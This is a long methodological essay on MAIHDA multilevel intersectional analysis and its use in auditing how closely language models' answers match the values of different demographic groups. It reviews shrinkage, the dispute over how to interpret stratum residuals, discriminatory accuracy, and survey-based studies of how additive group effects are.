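Leckie and colleagues show the effect on real reading scores from 5,451 German pupils in 40 strata. One stratum contained only three pupils, all immigrant boys whose parents had high-status jobs but no university entrance certificate. Their raw average was 362 points. The first model pulls every stratum towards the overall average of 478. It estimates 438 for these boys, which keeps 36 percent of the gap between their raw average and the overall average. The second model pulls each stratum towards its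 own additive prediction, which was 463 for this one. It estimates 458, which keeps 5 percent of the gap between the raw average and that prediction. Three pupils are too few to show which figure is nearest the truth, but the additive prediction for immigrant boys is usually a better guess than the average for everyone.

Shrinkage doesn't affect all groups equally. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the very small strata all belong to one minority, because the estimates for that minority will then be systematically closer to the additive prediction than those for other people. In a general survey, they often do. MAIHDA is therefore least able to detect interactions in the groups that prompted research on intersectionality. An auditor with a specific hypothesis about a rare group should recruit more of its members, as Pew did for Black adults.

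### MAIHDA or a regression with every interaction

The older approach is an ordinary regression with a term for every combination of attributes, which takes 384 coefficients for the tutorial's data. MAIHDA needs 13, plus a single variance that describes all 384 interactions. The full regression's predictions are the raw means of the strata, so comparing the two methods tests whether MAIHDA's shrunken means are more accurate than the raw ones.

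Simulations can answer this because the researcher knows the true values. According to Leckie and colleagues, *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* (Bell, Holman and Jones, 2019) mostly used simulated data without interactions and counted how often each method reported one anyway. MAIHDA with main effects had the lowest false positive rate, below raw means and MAIHDA without main effects.

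Van Dusen and colleagues used the physics test scores of 5,955 American students to simulate about 3,000 data sets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 students each. Each data set had 20 strata, the smallest of which made up less than 1 percent of the sample on average. MAIHDA's predictions were more accurate than the raw means, and the advantage grew as strata became smaller. Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer compared seven methods in two studies in 2022. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was more accurate than MAIHDA under any condition. For continuous outcomes, random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) were generally the most robust, but the researchers still recommended MAIHDA at every sample size. Their endorsement of its stratum means is more persuasive because Lizotte and Bauer have also criticized MAIHDA.

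Leckie and colleagues derived formulas for the size of the advantage. With a VPC of 15 percent, a PCV of 90 percent and ten people per stratum, the formulas imply that raw means overstate the variance between strata by 57 percent, while MAIHDA understates it by 36 percent without main effects and by 8 percent with main effects. A table of raw means from a small survey would therefore make groups look more different in their agreement with a language model than they are.

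These formulas assume that MAIHDA's second model is true and that interactions are normally distributed. Leckie and colleagues defend this as closer to reality than the alternatives, since most real inequalities are largely additive. The assumption is reasonable for people but less safe for language models, which might treat most combinations additively but respond very differently to a few that are the subject of strong stereotypes or targeted safety training. Even when shrinkage improves overall accuracy across strata, it makes the estimate worse for a small stratum whose unusual average happens to be correct.

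A regression with interaction terms is still a sensible choice when the auditor has only a few large strata, because MAIHDA needs more than a handful of strata to estimate how much the interactions vary. Two genders and four races, for example, give eight stratum means and so eight degrees of freedom. The baseline and main effects use five of these, which leaves three for estimating the interaction variance.

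### How the choice of categories changes the result

Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, tested how much the definition of the strata matters. The data came from more than 42,000 staff and students at 46 European research organisations, who said whether they had experienced gender-based violence. Humbert defined the strata using each of the 255 possible subsets of eight attributes, from a single attribute to all eight, and fitted the models for each subset.

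For the same people and the same outcome, the VPC ranged from 1 percent for strata defined by sexual orientation and domestic or international status to 21 percent for strata defined by ethnic minority status and disability. It varied with the attributes that defined the strata but showed no clear relationship to the number of strata. Selections that included age or the distinction between staff and students tended to have the highest VPCs. Because the VPC depends on the categories chosen, an audit that reports "demographics explain 6 percent" should name the demographics.

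Humbert crossed gender identity with trans status to make six strata, and the VPC rose from 5 to 10 percent when the main effects were added. That would make the PCV negative, meaning that the main effects explained a negative share of the variance between strata. A more plausible explanation is that six strata are too few to estimate the variance reliably. Crossing all eight attributes produced more than 1,100 strata, but 39 percent of them contained only one person.

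Broad categories cause a different problem, because they move differences between groups into the within-stratum variance, where analysts are unlikely to look for them. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025) divided the category "Asian" into 19 subgroups in a study of 16,810 American physics students. The subgroups' average scores on the final test spanned 15.4 percentage points. The average for all Asian students was off by 4 points for a typical subgroup, which the study equates to four or five weeks of teaching.

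A broad category can even create an interaction. Suppose Indian and Vietnamese respondents differ in their agreement with a model, but the gap between men and women is the same in both groups. If most of the Asian men in the survey are Indian and most of the Asian women are Vietnamese, the gap between Asian men and Asian women will include part of the difference between Indian and Vietnamese respondents. It will then differ from the gap in other racial groups, and this difference will appear in MAIHDA as an interaction between race and gender.

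Finer categories aren't always the solution. Holman and Walker (2020) point out in *Understanding unequal ageing* that an analyst who keeps subdividing will eventually have one person in each stratum and be unable to say anything about groups. They suggest using gender, ethnicity, age and socio-economic position by default and adding other attributes where the topic calls for them. Religion and politics would be obvious additions for an audit of values. Since the choice of categories can change the results so much, it would help if auditors fixed the categories before seeing the data or reported results for several sets.

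### The dispute over main effects and residuals

Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020), in *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, objected to interpreting stratum residuals as interactions. They accepted that MAIHDA estimates stratum means without bias and that its division of those means into two parts is mathematically correct. But they argued that MAIHDA's main effects describe an artificial population in which every stratum is the same size, and that differences from that baseline have no clear meaning. They preferred ordinary regression, with a penalty on large coefficients to deal with small strata.

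One of their simulations contains 100,000 people who may have any of five characteristics. Each characteristic raises the outcome by 1, and having both of the first two raises it by 1 more. Seventy percent of people have the first characteristic and, independently, 70 percent have the second. An ordinary regression with only main effects estimates that the first characteristic adds 1.7, because 70 percent of those who have it also get the extra point. MAIHDA estimates 1.5, which would be the average effect if only half of them got the extra point.

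The same data give three correct values for the interaction among people with both characteristics, depending on the baseline. The interaction is +0.25 with MAIHDA's main effects, +0.09 with those of the ordinary regression, and +1 when measured from people with neither characteristic.

In reply, Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, agreed that researchers had been unclear about the baseline but said that the critics had misdescribed it. MAIHDA doesn't give every stratum equal weight. The weight is

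weight = 1 ÷ (between-stratum variance + within-stratum variance ÷ number of people)

When strata are very large, the second part of the sum becomes negligible and all the weights are nearly equal. When strata are small and differ little from one another, the second part dominates and the weights are nearly proportional to size. In the invented audit of agreement scores, the second model would give a stratum of 200 people about nine times the weight of a stratum of ten, compared with 20 times if strata were weighted by headcount. In the critics' simulation, even the smallest stratum had more than 1,000 people and the VPC was about 67 percent, far above anything in real applications, so the weights came out equal.

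Evans and colleagues also denied that a headcount is the more natural baseline, because it lets the majority define what is average. They consider this a form of erasure in research that aims to make minorities visible. To test whether the choice of baseline matters in practice, they built a *constrained* MAIHDA. It first fits an ordinary regression with main effects, which counts each person once, and then divides what is left over into a stratum part and an individual part. The residuals from the constrained and standard versions had a correlation of 0.98 on the body mass index of 32,788 Americans in 382 strata, and 0.87 on the critics' simulated data.

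The reply shows that the baseline made little difference in one large health survey, but the lower correlation suggests that it does matter when strata are large and very different from one another. The critics are therefore still right that a residual is a gap from a particular average, and that readers can't interpret it until they know how the analyst weighted the strata.

Later work has not settled the matter. He and colleagues, including Lizotte and Bauer, used MAIHDA in their Canadian study and reported the VPC, the PCV and a predicted probability for each stratum, but deliberately didn't interpret the residuals. In a separate 2024 critique, Wilkes and Karimi objected to collinearity in MAIHDA's structure, among other things, and again recommended ordinary regression with interaction terms. Evans, Borrell and Bell defended the method in *Clarifications on the intersectional MAIHDA approach*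 (2024). In a tutorial from the same year, Evans and colleagues still treat residuals as interactions, though they now define each kind of average before using it.

### Fitting the models to a language model's behaviour

No published study appears to have fitted both MAIHDA models to the agreement between people's values and a language model's, although the method allows it. For instance, the scores that Wightman and colleagues gave to individual European respondents have the right form. But an auditor can choose among several outcomes, and what the statistics mean depends on which one is chosen.

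| Outcome | What varies within a stratum | What a stratum residual means |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's agreement with the model's default answers | People | The group agrees with the model more or less than its main effects predict |
| Answers to persona prompts | Prompt wording and random sampling | The simulated group has an effect specific to the combination |
| Simulated answer minus real answer | Mostly people | The simulated interaction differs from the real one |

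Agreement scores measure default resemblance. They are the easiest case because the individuals are still people, so the VPC, PCV and shrinkage work as they do in a health survey. Coarse scores need some care because rounding can lead MAIHDA to flag interactions that don't exist.

With simulated answers, the "individuals" in a stratum are repeated runs of the same persona prompt. Their variance depends on the wording of the prompt and on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Suppose the between-stratum variance is 0.0006, as in the invented survey, but repeated runs have a variance of only 0.0001. The VPC is then 86 percent instead of 6 percent, although the simulated groups are no further apart than the real ones. If the model gave the same answer every time it saw a given prompt, the VPC would be 100 percent. A higher VPC therefore doesn't show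 that a model exaggerates the differences between groups. It is fairer to compare the between-stratum variances, measured on the survey's scale.

The same problem affects other measures based on shares of variance. In the test of simulated survey answers, party explained up to 7.6 times as much variation as it does among real people. Some of that excess could have come from simulated members of the same party giving answers that were too similar.

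With simulated data, rare groups are as easy to sample as common ones. An auditor can run the prompt for Black Republicans a thousand times, and shrinkage will almost disappear. But these runs are not independent observations, because they all share any quirk of the prompt's wording. The auditor should use the same set of wordings for every stratum and include wording as a second grouping, which makes the model *cross-classified*. Evans and colleagues describe this kind of model for people who belong to both a stratum and a school, and it would also suit a survey that covers several countries.

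Averaging over survey questions can also hide interactions. If a model overstates agreement among Muslim women by 6 points on one question and understates it by 6 on another, the average will show no interaction. The auditor can fit each question separately or add a term that lets every stratum's residual differ by question. Another extension, *random slopes*, lets the effect of another variable differ between strata. Evans and colleagues cite a study that used random slopes to compare the birthweight gap between twins and single babies across strata of mothers. In an audit, they could show whether a new version of a model gains more agreement from some combined groups than from others.

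To measure persona fidelity, an auditor might fit MAIHDA once to the human answers and once to the simulated ones, then compare the residuals. This comparison can mislead because the two fits may weight the strata differently, which was the issue in the dispute with Lizotte and colleagues. Human strata are often small, and the differences between them are small compared with the differences among people within them, so the human analysis will weight strata roughly by size. Simulated strata can have thousands of consistent runs each, so that analysis will weight them almost equally. In the critics' example, weighting by size gave an interaction of +0.09 and weighting equally gave +0.25, even though the stratum means were identical. A perfect simulator could therefore appear to exaggerate a human interaction almost threefold.

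Using simulation error as the outcome avoids this. For each survey respondent, the auditor subtracts the real answer from the average simulated answer for that person's stratum, then fits the two models to the differences. This leaves only one set of weights, and a residual of zero means that the simulated interaction matches the real one, whatever its size. The differences have to keep their signs. If the auditor instead uses the absolute error for each stratum, small strata will look worse than large ones even for a perfect simulator, because the averages of their real answers are less precise. Using simulation error as the outcome also brings back the full shrinkage, because the number of real respondents again limits what the analysis can detect. With thirty Black Republicans and the variances of the invented survey, the analysis would keep only 16 percent of any error specific to them,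 however many times the auditor ran the prompt.

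## How much group membership says about a person's agreement with a model

Two strata can have clearly different averages even when their members' scores largely overlap. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.2 standard deviations in how closely they agree with a language model. Each group's mean is then 0.1 standard deviations from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.01, compared with 1 within them, and the VPC is about 1 percent. If an auditor picks one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group will have the higher score about 56 percent of the time. This probability is called the *AUC* (area under the curve), and guessing would give 50 percent. Yet in a survey with 25,000 people in each group, the gap would be more than 20 standard errors from zero, far too large to attribute to chance.

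*Discriminatory accuracy*, the "DA" in MAIHDA, is how well a person's stratum predicts that person's outcome. Merlo has long warned epidemiologists not to judge groups by their averages without checking discriminatory accuracy. *An Original Stepwise Multilevel Logistic Regression Analysis of Discriminatory Accuracy* (2016), by Merlo and colleagues, studied psychotropic drug use in the Swedish city of Malmö. Neither people's neighbourhood nor their age, sex and income accurately identified who used the drugs. A programme aimed at the "high-risk" groups would therefore have reached many people who didn't need it and missed many users in the "low-risk" groups. *Precision public health*, a study of opioid prescriptions in Sweden, warns that such labels may also stigmatize people. *Geographical and sociodemographic differences in statin dispensation after acute myocardial infarction* says researchers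 may single out groups when discriminatory accuracy is high, but should avoid emphasizing differences between averages when it is low.

The rule makes sense for a company that wants to adapt a model to its users. If Muslims agree with the model slightly less than other people do, the company might change the model's answers for every user it takes to be Muslim. With low discriminatory accuracy, many of those users would get a change they didn't want, and most of the people whose values the model represents badly would get no change.

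The VPC is less useful for audits of treatment, because a gap between groups can be harmful even when discriminatory accuracy is low and group membership is a poor guide to individual ratings. Suppose a model rates one group's résumés 0.2 standard deviations below another's for no good reason, and the top 5 percent of all applicants get an interview. About 6 percent of the favoured group and 4 percent of the other group will then be interviewed, so the favoured group's interview rate is about 1.5 times as high, although the VPC is only 1 percent.

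### Reading the VPC and the PCV together

The VPC and the PCV can each be high or low regardless of the other.

| | High PCV | Low PCV |
|---|---|---|
| **High VPC** | Strata differ a lot, and main effects explain most of the differences | Strata differ a lot, in ways that an audit of single attributes would miss |
| **Low VPC** | Strata overlap heavily, and their small differences mostly add up | Strata overlap heavily, and their small differences are mostly specific to combinations |

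The Canadian study of access to a regular provider belongs in the top left, with a VPC of 23 percent and an implied PCV of roughly 80 percent. *An intersectional analysis providing more precise information on inequities in self-rated health*, a Swedish study, belongs in the bottom left. Age and survey year alone gave an AUC of 0.60, and adding the socioeconomic and demographic attributes as main effects raised it to 0.67. Replacing the main effects with full intersectional strata did not improve it further.

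Results in the bottom right need the most caution. The PCV is a share of the between-stratum variance, so when that variance is tiny, small estimation errors can change the PCV a great deal. A low PCV can also make interactions seem more important than they are. The share of all individual variance that is due to interactions is the VPC multiplied by one minus the PCV. With a VPC of 1 percent and a PCV of 40 percent, that share is 0.6 percent. With a VPC of 20 percent and a PCV of 90 percent, it is 2 percent, more than three times as much, even though an auditor would call the second result "mostly additive".

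The cutoff for a high VPC is a convention. He and colleagues rate discriminatory accuracy as absent for a VPC up to 1 percent, poor up to 5, fair up to 10, good up to 20, very good up to 30 and excellent above that. These labels come from health research, and nobody has shown that they suit agreement with a language model.

### Agreement with ten models across Europe

Wightman and colleagues did the most detailed study so far of how agreement with language models varies among individuals. They used all 50,116 respondents in the latest wave of the European Social Survey and 47 of its questions on values and opinions, including trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions in English, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer to a question as its position. Their main analysis left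 out eight questions that at least one model never answered.

For each respondent and question, they computed an agreement score:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of answer options

A respondent's overall score is the average over all questions. The mean for the whole sample ranged from 0.581 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one version of Mistral Medium 3.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. These means are a poor ranking of how well the models represent Europeans, because the two highest scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tend to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The overall scores also shifted when Wightman and colleagues resampled the models' answers, while the differences between groups stayed much the same.

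Those differences mostly followed social advantage. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar occupations agreed more with the models, and religious people agreed less. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority scored 0.01 below average. Some results fit this pattern less well. For example, people on farms or in the countryside scored 0.0145 above average, more than people in any other type of area.

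Judging the size of such gaps requires knowing how much individuals vary. Country of residence explains 27.8 percent of the variance in agreement with Claude Opus 4.6, and the standard deviation of the country averages is 0.0315. These figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.06 among individuals. The same calculation for Mistral Large gives nearly the same result. The table is based on this figure and on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve in each group.

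| Comparison | Gap in mean agreement | Gap in standard deviations | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.0095 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.0385 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 1.5 | 0.85 |

Gender therefore barely predicts whether a particular European agrees with these models, while religion predicts it moderately well. Even so, if Muslims and Protestants were paired at random, the Muslim would agree with a model more than the Protestant does in about 27 percent of pairs.

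Some of these gaps could reflect how people use rating scales rather than what they value. To check, Wightman and colleagues scored an imaginary model that always gave the midpoint answer. Groups can differ in their agreement with such a model only if some give more extreme answers than others. Groups did differ, but not in a way that could explain the main results. Differences in how extreme people's answers are probably matter most for the real models that often choose the midpoint.

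### Country and social position

A country could score highly just because it has many graduates and few religious people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues used the 15 socio-demographic variables to estimate how likely each respondent was to live in their own country. They then gave more weight to people who were unusual for their country, so that every national sample resembled Europe as a whole. If social composition explained the differences between countries, the country averages should have moved much closer together.

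Reweighting the samples only slightly reduced the differences between countries. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.0231 to 0.0228 for DeepSeek V4. The largest drop was for Mistral Large, from 0.0168 to 0.0143. However, the reweighted samples still differed somewhat, especially in religious denomination, which had some of the widest gaps in agreement. A better balance of religions might have reduced the country differences further, though probably not enough to remove them.

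The next analysis predicted each person's agreement score from country alone, from the 15 socio-demographic variables alone, and from both. R² is the share of variance explained, calculated here on respondents not used to fit the predictions. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variance for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15 and 22 percent for the other eight models, at least as much as the 15 socio-demographic variables together. Using both explained the most, from 27.8 percent for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

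Twenty-one of the questions describe a person, such as someone to whom being rich is important, and ask respondents how similar they are to that person. When Wightman and colleagues used only these questions, country explained much less of people's agreement with the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek and with Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to the socio-demographic variables. Country may matter more for opinions on public issues because national politics and media shape those opinions.

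Studies of people's own survey answers also give mixed results. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that answers to the World Values Survey vary more with country than with gender, age, education or income. Using data from the same survey, *DVMap* (2026) found that religion, income or occupation predicts some kinds of values better than country does. The two findings are compatible because the first comparison left out religion and occupation and did not look for exceptions among particular kinds of values.

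Country and social position may predict a person's answer to a particular question poorly, even though they explain 28 to 43 percent of the variance in agreement scores in the European results. That share is very good to excellent by the standards of health research, but an agreement score is an average over about 40 questions, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to a person's answer on any one of them. If group membership explained just 1 percent of the variance in agreement on each question, always in the same direction, and everything else were independent from question to question, group membership would explain about 29 percent of the variance in the average.

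### What the test for interactions can detect

Wightman and colleagues made each prediction from socio-demographic variables with both a linear regression that had only main effects and boosted trees. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They can represent interactions because a tree can split people by religion and then split only Muslims by gender. Both methods allow any pattern within a single attribute, such as higher agreement among the middle-aged than among the young or old, so if boosted trees predict much better, interactions are the likely reason.

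For every language model except Mistral Large, boosted trees predicted agreement only slightly better than additive models did. Wightman and colleagues conclude from this that large groups rarely deviate from their additive predictions. Boosted trees gained moderately when they included country, which the researchers take to mean that social position works in much the same way across Europe.

The word "large" matters in that conclusion. Suppose one stratum contains 1 percent of respondents and its members score one standard deviation below their additive prediction. That gap would be 0.06, wider than the gap between Protestants and Muslims, yet it would add only about 1 percent to the total variance (0.01 × 0.99 × 1²). Even if boosted trees predicted the stratum perfectly, R² would rise by about one percentage point, which looks like "not much improvement" on a chart.

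The survey has enough data to find such a stratum directly. One percent of the sample is about 500 people, and the standard error of their mean would be less than 0.05 standard deviations. The gap would be more than 20 times that error, so it would show up clearly in a MAIHDA residual. Boosted trees also have to approximate the additive effects, which a linear regression represents exactly. Any accuracy lost there would offset a gain from interactions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that interactions don't account for much of the overall variance, but weak evidence about any particular minority.

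### How agreement scores fold people's answers

The agreement score has a second problem, which would remain even if every stratum were large. It measures how far a person's answer is from the model's but not in which direction, so people on opposite sides of the model's answer can get the same score.

Suppose a question has five options, and identities A and B each raise people's answers by one point. For simplicity, assume everyone in a stratum gives the same answer.

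| Stratum | Answer | Agreement if the model answers 3 | Agreement if the model answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A only | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B only | 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The answers are perfectly additive. If the model answers 5, the agreement scores are additive too, because everyone's answer is on the same side of the model's. If the model answers 3, average agreement is 0.9 both for people with identity A and for people without it, and the same is true of B. Neither identity then has a main effect on agreement, and all the variance between strata is interaction. The PCV would be zero, even though people's values contain no interaction.

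Folding can also hide an interaction. If people with exactly one of the identities answer 4 and everyone else answers 2, the effect of each identity depends entirely on the other. But a model that answers 3 is one point away from every stratum, so all four agreement scores are 0.8.

Answers vary more within real groups than in the table, which makes the false interaction smaller. If the answers in each stratum followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the false interaction would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.04. It would be smaller still if the identities shifted answers by less than a full point. Averaging over many questions may cancel out some of the remainder, but it may also cancel out real interactions.

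Folding might help explain why Mistral Large was the exception in the European study. Folding creates interactions when many people fall on both sides of a model's answer, as they will when the model often answers near the middle. But Claude Opus 4.7 also tends towards the middle, and boosted trees produced no comparable gain for it, so folding can't be the whole explanation. For most of the models, the scores may be near-additive partly because the models' answers lie to one side of most groups.

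An auditor can avoid folding by analysing each question separately and keeping the sign of the difference between the person's answer and the model's. A model with no identity in its prompt gives everyone the same answer to a question, so subtracting that answer changes no interaction, and the signed differences are additive exactly when people's own answers are. Absolute agreement is still the right measure of how well the model matches people, but it is a poor basis for concluding whether their values are additive.

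### Predicting people from their demographics or their values

If demographic groups overlap so much, other information about people may predict their judgements better. The newest evidence, on taste, comes from *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026), which reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. A model used a small sample of each person's judgements to place them on a few dimensions, then predicted the rest of their judgements. For facial attractiveness, predictions based only on other people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.590 with the person's actual ratings. Adding 20 of the person's own ratings raised this to 0.622. For artworks, adding 100 ratings raised the correlation from about 0.43 to 0.55.

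The dimensions that predicted people's taste were poor predictors of their demographics. In the art data, a person's position strongly predicted whether they preferred abstract or figurative work but did not predict their age or sex. In the face data, position identified a rater's group, out of four defined by sex and sexual orientation, 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Higashi found that 28 percent of the art raters were on the opposite side of the main dimension from the population average, so the average did not indicate which kind of art they preferred. This reversal was much less common among students in Japan and China who rated some of the same artworks. Values may be more closely related to demographics than taste is, particularly in religion and politics.

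Judgements of offensive language are closer to values. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people rated the same texts. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63 and 71 percent. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites an earlier study by Hu and Collier in which demographic and similar variables explained less than 10 percent of the variance in most of the subjective tasks covered.

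Wang and colleagues then tested whether language models predict ratings better when the prompt includes the rater's demographics. Accuracy on individual ratings hardly changed (0.587 without demographics, 0.588 or 0.589 with them, depending on the prompt). But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text over all its raters, including demographics raised the correlation with the real averages from 0.434 to as much as 0.543. They explain that averaging over more people reduces the effect of individual quirks, which no demographic profile can predict, while systematic group effects remain.

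That explanation is sound, but it may not account for the whole gain. A model given only the text gets the same input for every rater, so its average answer may be close to a plain yes or no. A model given many profiles can vary its answers, and their average may track the real share of offended people more closely even if the model represents no group accurately. At the group level, where this matters less, the improvement was much smaller, with the correlation rising from 0.269 to 0.301 at best.

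Basic demographics explain little of the lasting differences between people, even when researchers separate those differences from the noise in single ratings. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) did this for eight datasets of safety ratings in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, using multilevel models that allow some raters to be stricter overall than others. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity accounted for an average of 5.25 percent of the variance between raters. When cultural zone, a grouping of countries with similar values, replaced these demographics, it accounted for 5.08 percent. The much higher figures in the European study therefore can't come from averaging alone. That study also had data on religion, education, income and political interest, and it measured agreement with models whose opinions are closer to some social groups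 than to others.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether the effects of demographics differ between cultural zones. They found clear evidence of such interactions in only one of eight datasets. That dataset, with about 153,000 ratings from 4,300 people, was the largest and the only one whose designers had balanced age and gender within each zone. This suggests that the tests on the other seven may have missed interactions that exist.

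*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between demographics and values. A language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short description of the values behind them, called a *value profile*. A second model then learned to predict the person's other ratings from the value profile, the full set of demographics or the original ratings. The profiles kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the ratings in each of the four larger datasets. In four of the five datasets that included demographics, the profiles were more informative than all available demographic attributes combined.

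The researchers also sorted people into clusters with similar value profiles. In a dataset on toxic language, two clusters predicted ratings better than country did, and four clusters were spread almost evenly across all the demographic groups. People differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxic language in general. Dividing the raters into finer demographic groups would probably not have revealed that difference.

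The exception was OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys, where demographics were more informative than value profiles because they included political affiliation. Four clusters still predicted answers slightly better than self-described ideology did, but the clusters largely reproduced ideological groups, and one consisted almost entirely of conservatives. Political affiliation is close to a statement of values, so this result is weaker evidence about attributes such as gender or race.

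The comparison also favours value profiles because they come from the person's own answers to similar questions. An auditor or company that knows only someone's demographics can't write such a profile. Sorensen and colleagues found that profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions, and they still recommend collecting demographics to check whether a system serves some groups worse than others.

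## Whether people's own answers add up across identities

A simulation that adds the effects of two identities is wrong only where real people's answers differ from that sum. To judge persona fidelity, an auditor therefore needs to know how large those differences are.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this to check whether addition was a fair standard for the models they tested. They used 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 closed questions, on subjects such as crime, religion, science and the economy, and 2,524 to 10,221 respondents. They grouped respondents by seven attributes (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) with 31 categories in all. For each single identity and each combination of two or three, they calculated how the group answered each question, as long as at least 20 of its members had answered.

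### Shifts from the population

One question asked how much people worry about paying their bills. The table compares everyone's answers with those of people earning at least $100,000.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| High earners | 12% | 43% | 45% |
| Steering vector | −22 | +2 | +20 |

The bottom row is the *steering vector*, which is the group's distribution of answers minus the population's. (Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated it from unrounded shares, so two entries differ by a point from what the rows above would give.) Its size is the *total variation distance*, the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. For high earners it is 22 percent, or 0.22.

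Most identities shift answers much less than that. The average distance from the population was 0.088 for religion, 0.080 for race, 0.071 for party and 0.039 for gender. Religion had the largest effect on most topics, race had the largest effect on crime and the economy, and party had the largest effect only in the explicitly political waves.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compute the additive prediction for a pair of identities by adding the two steering vectors to the population's distribution. This applies the formula behind the interaction contrast to each answer option separately.

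### The contest between one identity and two

For each pair and each question, the researchers compared the pair's real steering vector with the sum of the two single vectors and with each single vector alone. The best match was the one with the highest *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their length. For instance, if high earners and Republicans both worry less about bills than average, the comparison tests whether the answers of high-earning Republicans look more like the sum of both shifts or like one of them.

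Even in a perfectly additive population, the sum would lose about half the contests. When one identity hardly shifts the answers, the sum points in almost the same direction as the other identity alone, so chance decides the result. Sampling noise is large because the strata are small. With 100 people and four equally popular options, it produces an average distance of about 0.07 on its own, roughly as much as the effect of party. The sum also has to beat both single identities, so noise that favours either one can make it lose.

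To find the highest score anyone could expect, Rennard and Xypolopoulos built artificial strata whose true answers were exactly additive. They drew as many artificial respondents for each stratum as its real counterpart had, then ran the same comparison.

| Minimum size of stratum | Sum wins among real people | Sum wins in a perfectly additive population |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 44.4% | 49.3% |
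| 200 people | 47.8% | 52.5% |

The first row covers 236,752 contests. Real people scored 90 percent of their attainable maximum, while GPT-4o-mini scored less than a third of its own on the same strata.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos attribute the remaining five points to noise, because the human score and the ceiling both rise as strata get larger. But the ceiling already accounts for sampling noise, and the gap between the two barely shrinks (from 4.9 points to 4.7). Survey weights may add some noise that the artificial strata lack. The gap could also arise because the additive prediction counts some effects twice.

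The same thing happens in the invented population of 100 people used earlier to explain the interaction contrast, where race and party are related. The formula predicts 78.5 percent agreement among its Black Democrats, but the true figure is 70 percent. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the same formula on a real population in which race, party, religion and income are all related, so their test could make people's answers look slightly less than additive even if no identities interacted.

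A less reassuring explanation is that addition works almost perfectly for most strata and questions but fails badly for a few. If the sum never won in a tenth of the contests and addition held perfectly in the rest, the overall score would also be about 44 percent. The pooled result can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### How much of each identity remains in the pair

The contest considers only direction, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos also estimated how much of each shift survives in the combination:

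pair's steering vector ≈ α × first vector + β × second vector

If the effects of two identities add perfectly, both weights are 1. If the answers reflect only one identity, its weight is 1 and the other's is 0. Among real pairs, the median for each weight was 0.95. The estimates varied widely, so these medians describe a typical pair and don't show that every pair is additive.

The researchers then tested whether the shift for each pair was larger than addition predicts. They squared the length of the pair's real steering vector, subtracted the squared length of the additive prediction and corrected for noise. The average difference was −0.0008, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0011 to −0.0006. That is about 5 percent of the typical squared length for a pair, so real pairs are slightly less distinctive than addition predicts. Double counting would push the difference in this negative direction.

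Large interactions could cancel out and leave an average near zero, but squaring makes this less likely. An extra effect in a random direction lengthens the vector on average, just as a random step sideways takes a walker further from where they started. Many large interactions would therefore have produced a surplus, unless a shortfall from double counting or another source offset it.

In a further check, the researchers calculated the single-identity answers from a random half of the respondents and used them to predict the pair's answers in the other half. The average error was a distance of 0.106, smaller than the average distance of 0.134 between two random halves of the same pair. The single-identity groups are much larger, so their averages are less noisy. In a survey of this size, adding the figures for Black people and for Republicans would therefore usually be a better guide to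 Black Republicans than asking a few of them, provided they resemble the pairs in the test.

### Growing more distinctive without a surplus

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that groups become more distinctive as identities accumulate. They measured distinctiveness as the squared length of the steering vector, which averaged 0.0082 for one identity, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, a 2.5-fold increase from one to three. They subtracted the expected noise, so the increase isn't just a result of small groups having noisier answers. Distinctiveness also grew in all 35 possible sets of three attributes, by a factor of between 2.1 and 4.6, which shows that the increase doesn't depend on a few unusual attributes.

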